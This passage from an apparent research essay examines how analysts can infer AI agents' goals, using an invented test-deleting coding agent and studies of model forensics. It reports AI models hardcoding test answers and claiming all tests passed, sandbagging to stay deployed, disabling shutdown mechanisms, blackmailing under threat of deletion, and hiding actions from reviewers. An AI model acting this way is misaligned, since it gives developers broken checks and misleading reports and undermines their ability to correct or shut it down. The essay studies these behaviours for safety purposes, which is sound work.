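An analyst therefore has to assume something that the behaviour does not show, usually that the agent is fairly competent. Eysenbach and colleagues' formula includes one version of this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about inferring human preferences, warn that it fails when errors are systematic. For example, a coding agent that misreads one date format every time would appear to prefer wrong dates. For language-model agents, the assumption has some support, because companies train models to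 follow instructions and the log usually contains the instruction, but it is least reliable in episodes where the agent failed.

Knowing that an agent is competent isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an agent that always picks the action it believes is best, pursues a goal the observer can measure, and knows exactly how its decisions turn out in familiar conditions. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease related to blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure constant.

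The AI might have either of two internal models of the disease that match all past observations equally well. Under the first, treatment A helps 20% of the new patients and treatment B helps 80%. Under the second, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. The AI would choose B under the first model and A under the second, and its past decisions don't show which model it has. In general, the AI's own estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

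The agent's past behaviour narrows the range of possible decisions a little, and in other cases it can rule out a decision. It is more likely to do so when the new condition was already common in the old data, or when the observer has seen the agent in several environments. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. The medical AI may have learned to pursue a notion of health that differs from the measured one. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases measured as healthy, the guaranteed range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range is −1 to 1.

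The coding agent's 1,000 episodes come from projects where it could delete tests. If the company blocks deletions, those logs may not show whether the agent will report the failure, weaken the test or look for a way around the block.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives reasons to doubt an agent's answer when an analyst asks why it deleted the test. In one experiment, two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models still named one, and their answers were spread over the ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, they recovered it almost perfectly.

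The models also gave reasons for choices that were made by random sampling. Shkolnikov calls it "deferred commitment" when a researcher takes such a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. In an agent's log, reasoning written before a deletion is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the reasoning was part of the model's input when it chose the command. Such reasoning still isn't conclusive, because it doesn't always reflect what drives a model's answer, as Smith and colleagues point out.

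Shkolnikov warns of three further errors. One is "selection misattribution", which means assuming that the model preferred the output it gave. Models choose their words partly at random, so they can give an answer they rate lower than another. When models were asked about an equipment log, about one in five sampled answers was false wherever the sampling settings allowed a false answer, and some of the false answers came from models that preferred the true one. An agent that deletes a single test could likewise have done so by chance. The deletion would still count towards the agent's tendency to delete tests, because the developer loses the test either way, but it would be poor evidence of intent.

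"Utility misattribution" is assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because misleading someone brings an advantage. Shkolnikov tested this assumption in a simulated trading firm, where the model had traded on inside information and had to report to a manager. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the chance to mislead mattered. But the effect depended heavily on wording, shrinking to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the questions were phrased negatively.

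The last error, "emergence misattribution", is crediting the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or training. Telling the models exactly how to conceal the tip raised their preference for concealment by 48 and 24 points, compared with giving them only a motive. Crediting an agent with the idea of deleting tests would be a similar error if the idea came from a project note. However, where a goal came from does not determine whether the model intended the outcome. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it kept hinting after the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana", so under their definition it intended that outcome, even though the goal came from the prompt.

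### Uncertain beliefs

We usually work out people's intentions from their beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can make a good guess at the third. If a dog sits by the fridge, we can infer that it believes there is food inside, because we know that dogs like food. Smith and colleagues argue that with language models, we often know only the actions. It is unclear what desires a model has, if any, and its beliefs may change with the prompt.

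Researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so it seemed to have accepted the new identity. Prompts from a common honesty test assign more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent. With those prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always brought back the original identity. A false statement may be a lie, a sincere claim or part of a performance. Similarly, a coding agent may treat a project as a live product or as an exercise, and deleting a test means something different in each case.

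Direct tests of intent are also less reliable when the model's beliefs are unknown. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. A naive reading of their definition of intent implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped translating once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

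### Whether a goal is anything more than a good prediction

One could object that the search for the real goal is misguided. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his view, whether a system believes something is an objective matter, but only the success of the predictions can confirm it. Smith and colleagues take a similar view of beliefs, though they have doubts about applying it to language models.

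Recent evidence suggests the stance works well for capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and carried over to new kinds of question and new areas. Weaker models were much less predictable. The study covers beliefs about yes-or-no facts, so it doesn't show that goals predict an agent's behaviour equally well.

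Dennett's view also offers an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The agent that wants repairs and the agent that wants faults but always errs would behave identically everywhere, so under Dennett's stance we assume the rational one. This choice doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behavior. But Dennett sets aside irrationality as a "particularly knotty" problem, and analysts most need an answer when agents fail.

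Dennett's view does not support relabelling an episode's goal to match its outcome. He requires a system to be "reliably and voluminously predictable", and a goal chosen after each episode predicts nothing. "The agent wants a logging function" would be wrong far more often than "the agent wants to fix the test" as a forecast for the next 1,000 requests to fix a test.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a harder problem for defining goals by prediction. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. If every path leads to the same result, any movement fits the goal of reaching it. They conclude that such measures describe how well a model of the agent fits, rather than an objective property of the agent. The deleted tests are ambiguous in the same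 way, since the goals "remove this test", "get a clean run" and "satisfy the developer" can all lead to the same command.

Some of these rival goals matter because they fit an agent's past behaviour equally well but imply different behaviour in future. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted its behaviour in training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin. On the original levels, logs of the two agents could show the same behaviour.

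Two hypothetical coding agents could delete the same 60 tests, one to get clean runs and the other to remove tests it considers obsolete. If the project then rejects any run with a missing test, we would expect the agent that wants clean runs to stop deleting tests and perhaps weaken them instead. The other would still want the obsolete tests gone, and might ask the developer to approve their removal. Dennett's view can account for this difference if the goal we attribute to an agent has to predict what it would do in situations that haven't yet come up, but not if "behaviour" means only what is in the log.

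Some differences between goals may never affect behaviour. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left a keycard at home, where there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. An analyst can leave such questions open. But the difference between gaming the check and clearing out old tests will eventually affect behaviour, because a developer will change the rules.

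## Testing an explanation of behaviour by changing the situation

To find out why the invented coding agent deleted a test, an analyst can list the rival explanations, change the prompt or environment in a way that should lead to different behaviour depending on which explanation is right, and run the agent again. Three explanations remained for the agent's 60 deletions: it was gaming the check, it thought the test was obsolete, or it was following a project note. Several changes would help distinguish them.

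| Change | If it games the check | If it thinks the test obsolete | If it follows a project note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that all tests are current and must stay | Sometimes deletes the test anyway | Almost always keeps it | Almost always keeps it |
| Remove the project note | Still deletes it | Still deletes it | Keeps it |
| Reject any run with a missing test | Stops deleting, and may weaken the test instead | Still deletes it, or asks for permission | Still deletes it |

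Suppose the analyst restores one of the projects and makes the first change, and the agent deletes the test again. An agent that games the check might do this in 40% of runs. Each of the other two explanations predicts it in only 0.5%, for instance because the agent overlooked the new instruction. The first deletion had put gaming at 29% (29.4% before rounding) and the two rivals together at 71%. We multiply each figure by the chance of the second deletion:

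gaming: 0.294 × 0.4 = 0.1176

rivals: 0.706 × 0.005 = 0.0035

The probability of gaming is now 0.1176 / (0.1176 + 0.0035), or about 97%. A second analyst, who used different assumptions and put the probability at 88% after the first deletion, would now put it above 99%. With one well-chosen run, the analysts can nearly settle a disagreement that they could not settle from the original logs.

The result depends on how reliably the new instruction rules out rival explanations. If agents overlook such instructions in 5% of runs instead of 0.5%, the probability of gaming rises only to 77%. A run in which the agent keeps the test is much weaker evidence, because an agent that games the check would still keep the test 60% of the time. One such run lowers the probability of gaming from 29% to 20%, and ten in a row would lower it to about 0.3%.

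The calculation also assumes that the same cause operates in both runs. If the agent sometimes games the check and sometimes follows a note, a second deletion shows only why it deleted the test in the second run, and the probability for the first deletion stays at 29%. Restarting the agent shortly before the original deletion, as in the replay of recorded conversations, makes the assumption more plausible because the agent has the same files and the same earlier reasoning.

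If the agent deletes tests only out of a habit from training, it could keep deleting them despite the instruction. Rejecting runs with missing tests might expose such a habit, because the agent could keep deleting tests even when this no longer produced a clean run.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Adding an instruction also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the tests, and either could affect what the agent does. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), on agents that carry out long security tasks, controls for such effects with matched sets of three runs: one unchanged, one with a "rescue" that removes a suspected obstacle, and one with a placebo. All three use the same model, task, scaffold, limits, timing and seed for the environment's random choices.

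For the invented agent, the placebo could be a sentence of the same length about which version of the programming language the project uses. Suppose the analyst runs 100 matched pairs. In 20 pairs the agent deletes the test only in the run with the placebo, in five it does so only in the run with the real instruction, and in the other 75 both runs end the same way. The standard statistical test for matched pairs uses only the 25 pairs whose outcomes differ. If the instruction had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur in about 0.4% of experiments.

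A low rate of deletion can also mean that the agent seldom got as far as having to choose. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, put the same kind of dilemma to the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in several formats. The model could protect its assigned goal by doing something harmful, or refuse and lose the goal. The formats ranged from a question with a one-word answer to a simulated mailbox where the model had to discover the dilemma with tools. They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

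harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the formats that resembled an agent's work, harmful rates were low mostly because many runs never reached a decision, and less because of refusals. The same thing could happen with the invented agent if it repaired the fault in 80 of 100 new runs and deleted the test in 8 of the other 20. Its deletion rate would be 8% across all runs, but 40% across the runs where it still had a reason to delete the test, which is the rate the gaming explanation predicts.

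The format also affected Qwen's behaviour. A fictional background story shifted its preferences towards refusal. Harmful actions became more common when it answered with a tool call and rarer when it had to discover the dilemma. When an analyst builds a new environment to test an explanation, the behaviour may therefore become more or less common for reasons unrelated to that explanation.

The altered situation may also look like a test. Anthropic takes its main case studies of audited models from transcripts in which the model doesn't mention being evaluated, but says this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

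### Model forensics

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a particular concerning action. In *Model Incrimination*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) built six environments in which models take such actions. They read the model's reasoning to collect possible explanations, then tested those explanations, mainly by changing the environment. The true reason for an action was not known, so they looked for independent experiments that supported the same explanation.

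In one environment, a developer asks Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for type errors (values of the wrong kind) to a software library and then commit a file. The library already contains many type errors, so the new check blocks the commit. Kimi is supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it used a workaround that broke its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

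*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by the same team, sets out the predictions they tested. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it mistakenly thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The team concluded that Kimi was taking shortcuts to save effort.

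The team had more difficulty establishing whether Kimi knew that the developer would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would find the workaround, so a model that wanted to hide it should choose a narrow review more often after cheating. Kimi never showed this pattern. The team doesn't take this as proof that Kimi didn't know, because it might have recognised that it was being tested, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

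In another environment, the reasons for the model's behaviour were mixed. While improving a funding email for a company, Kimi K2.5 came across a legal review revealing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. According to an earlier post by Singh and Kroiz, the model disclosed its concerns in 65% of runs, but never did so when the legal review was harmless. Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together.

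Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate noticeably once several other factors had been removed. Somebody who tested each factor separately would have wrongly dismissed the country as irrelevant. The model also disclosed its concerns at different rates depending on the recipient, in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and Kroiz infer that it responded to the recipient's financial stake. But a company also writes to its board and to a reporter for different purposes, so changing the recipient isolates a single cause less well than removing a few paragraphs does.

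*Model Incrimination* reports that, in one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. None of the other models they studied did this. The paper also reports that frontier models, unlike weaker ones, game their rewards strategically.

### How far a single change can settle the matter

The team's later post lists ten behaviours, some from its own work and others from the literature, that looked concerning but turned out to have harmless explanations. In several cases, one change to the situation removed most or all of the behaviour. The last row below comes from elsewhere in the same post.

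| What the model did | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to its practice questions into its solution | They made it state after each turn whether it risked doing this | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when threatened with deletion | They removed an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals | The rate fell from 86% to 18% |
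| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool after that tool became corrupted | They explained what to do if the tool failed | It stopped |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated at puzzles | They made it play against a human | Most of the cheating disappeared |

The team chose the ten cases to illustrate that bad actions often have innocent causes, so the list can't show how often they do. Some of the interpretations are also open to doubt. For example, the team attributes the first case to poor judgement because Kimi stopped once it had to consider the risk. But a model that took the risk deliberately might also stop if it had to write an admission after every turn.

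The post advises analysts to count a confirmed prediction as substantial evidence but to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly designed. This advice is sensible for a test like Kimi's choice of review, which could go wrong in many ways. It is risky as a general rule, because an analyst who excuses every failure can never reject an explanation. It is better to estimate beforehand how often each explanation would lead to each result, as in the calculation for the second deletion.

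Another change is to make the suspected misbehaviour pointless. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models difficult problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control software's internal storage, and then the whole file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code.

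None of these searches could succeed, so a list of achieved outcomes would omit them. They were most common on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers did leak. That would explain why they kept searching, but they may also have had no information that the answers were missing and simply been trying to find them.

### The dispute over o3's deliberate underperformance

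In a well-known test, a model finds documentation stating that models scoring above 50% on arithmetic will not be deployed and will have their arithmetic knowledge removed. Some models then answer questions wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Singh and Kroiz studied a close variant and found that DeepSeek R1 often interpreted the documentation as an instruction to do badly.

They had tried two changes to clear up this confusion without telling the model to do its best. One removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, added neutral details to the documentation, and marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers only. The other replaced that passage with a change log that still quoted the criteria but said the developers had removed them so that the model would not see them. Both changes stopped R1 from sandbagging and also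 worked on OpenAI's o3. The earlier post implied that o3 had merely been confused.

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on the original study of o3, objected that some combination of changes can almost always make a misbehaviour disappear. Even a model that tends to act in ways that get it deployed might behave once the instructions are clear enough. Schoen also pointed to experiments that varied the consequence of a high score. With a minimal prompt that didn't mention deployment, o3's accuracy was still 10.6 percentage points lower when a high score meant losing deployment and arithmetic knowledge. Accuracy did not drop significantly under any of seven prompts when a high score only meant that somebody would update a spreadsheet or that the model would lose points.

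The reply conceded much of this and called the post's concluding sentence about o3 an oversight. The new figures answered the objection that mentioning deployment in the prompt had caused the effect. The reply still defended the two changes as targeted tests, developed on R1 and applied to o3 without further adjustment. It also described the o3 result as a side remark that nobody had investigated rigorously.

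Schoen's argument about o3 is the stronger one. If any odd remark about high scores confused o3, it should also have done worse when it stood to lose points. Its response to this particular consequence is consistent with o3 underperforming, at least some of the time, in order to be deployed or to keep its knowledge. Schoen claims no more than that. The figures don't establish how much of the sandbagging has this cause, and the two changes remain good evidence about R1, whose reasoning first suggested the misunderstanding.

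### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

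Researchers at Google DeepMind used a similar setup to test a simpler explanation for the early results, which many readers had taken as a sign that models want to survive. The explanation was that the model had received two conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. The researchers counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so it failed if it first looked around or saved its answers.

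| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message with no earlier mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that compliance takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after the maths problems are finished | 100% |

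Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions, in 500 runs each. In 89% of the non-compliant runs in the second situation, Gemini's reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

The last row is the most informative, because a strong wish to survive should make a model resist shutdown both before and after the maths is done, whereas a wish to finish the task should make it resist only before. Clearer instructions distinguish these explanations less well, because a model with a mild wish to survive might still obey a firm order. DeepMind's researchers accept that their results don't rule out such a mild wish.

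Palisade answered that clearer instructions had not removed the behaviour in every model it tried. DeepMind ran Palisade's version of the clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own. Palisade also pointed out that it had never claimed a survival drive and had instead hypothesised that models resist in order to complete their task. The two sides agree on that point, and the title of the journal paper reflects it.

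People still disagree about how worrying this is. Some critics of DeepMind's interpretation argue that a model which resists shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the dangerous way, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running. A more capable model could reach the same conclusion about many other tasks, and developers can't write an exception for each one. Those on DeepMind's side reply that if a goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it. A goal that a model carried from one situation to the next, whatever its instructions, would be far more alarming, and these experiments provide little evidence of one.

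### What agents write about themselves

An agent's reasoning can suggest explanations to test, but it can mislead if taken as the explanation itself. In the funding case, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once when justifying its actions. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, although ethics was not the motive the model mentioned most often. The warning-shot post also cites an experiment in which sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often models carried out blackmail.

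Experiments on a model's reasoning also need a control, such as neutral filler text. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to step into a conversation. Disrupting the format of a model's reasoning was enough to change its decisions, so counting changed decisions greatly overstates how much the content matters. A comparison of partial reasoning with neutral filler text showed that the content had a modest but statistically reliable effect.

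Closing reports raise a different problem, because agents choose what to include. In a September 2026 study of 5,851 sessions, agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions in these reports, though this figure is provisional because the study failed one of its own validation checks. A low share would not be dishonest in itself, since few developers want to hear about every file an agent opened. But some actions, such as deletions, matter much more, and an average over all actions can't show whether agents leave those out.

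Two models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which contradicted the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes and never explained the conflict. In a search task, for example, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test, then reported that all tests passed. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

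Neither model edited the test file, so a count of edited tests would miss all these episodes. A count of rewritten solutions would treat them alike. Kimi still broke the rule, but its openness is evidence against an attempt to deceive. For both models, what they said they would do was a poor guide to what they did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that in 200 written dilemmas, Kimi never chose a shortcut and Gemini chose one only twice.

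An analyst could combine the two kinds of evidence about the invented agent. If the agent keeps deleting tests after being told to leave them alone, and also stops mentioning the deletions, the two observations together make gaming more likely than either does alone. If it announces each deletion and asks the developer to confirm it, the analyst should look again for a misunderstanding.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal while allowing for ability

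An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be fully pursuing the goal. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness, or how fully an agent pursues a goal, that takes the agent's relevant abilities into account. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports Everitt and colleagues' finding that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance and generalises across tasks.

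A simple version of the idea compares what the agent achieves with what its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual success − success by chance) / (success its abilities allow − success by chance)

Suppose separate tests show that the example agent can locate the fault in 90% of projects and can repair 90% of the faults it is shown. If the two abilities are independent, it should find and repair the fault in 81% of projects. It does so in 70%, and repairs by chance are practically impossible, so its score is 0.70 / 0.81, or about 0.86. The agent might sometimes give up early or turn to something else. Alternatively, combining the two steps might be harder than doing each separately, in which case the 81% overestimates its ability.

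Arghal and colleagues allow for a different limitation, which is that an agent may be wrong about its surroundings. They had an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids with walls towards a goal square. First they changed the grids without changing the task's difficulty, for example by rotating them or swapping the start with the goal. The model's performance didn't change significantly, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal rather than following a habit such as moving right.

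A useless key had more influence on the model. Although there was no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them containing a key, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without the key. Relabelling runs by outcome would record the 17% as successes at fetching a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

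A small program trained to read the model's internal activity reconstructed the model's map of the grid. The reconstruction labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, ranging from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

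Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves. The reconstructed map may also differ from the one the model uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity one layer at a time, at the positions where they had read the map, its moves didn't change. Its moves changed only when they intervened in all layers at once and at certain other positions in the text.

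The same approach could in principle help with the deleted tests. If an analyst could read from the model's internal activity whether it represented a test as obsolete, the analyst could distinguish a mistaken deletion from a workaround. The analyst would then have to change that representation and see whether the agent kept the test.
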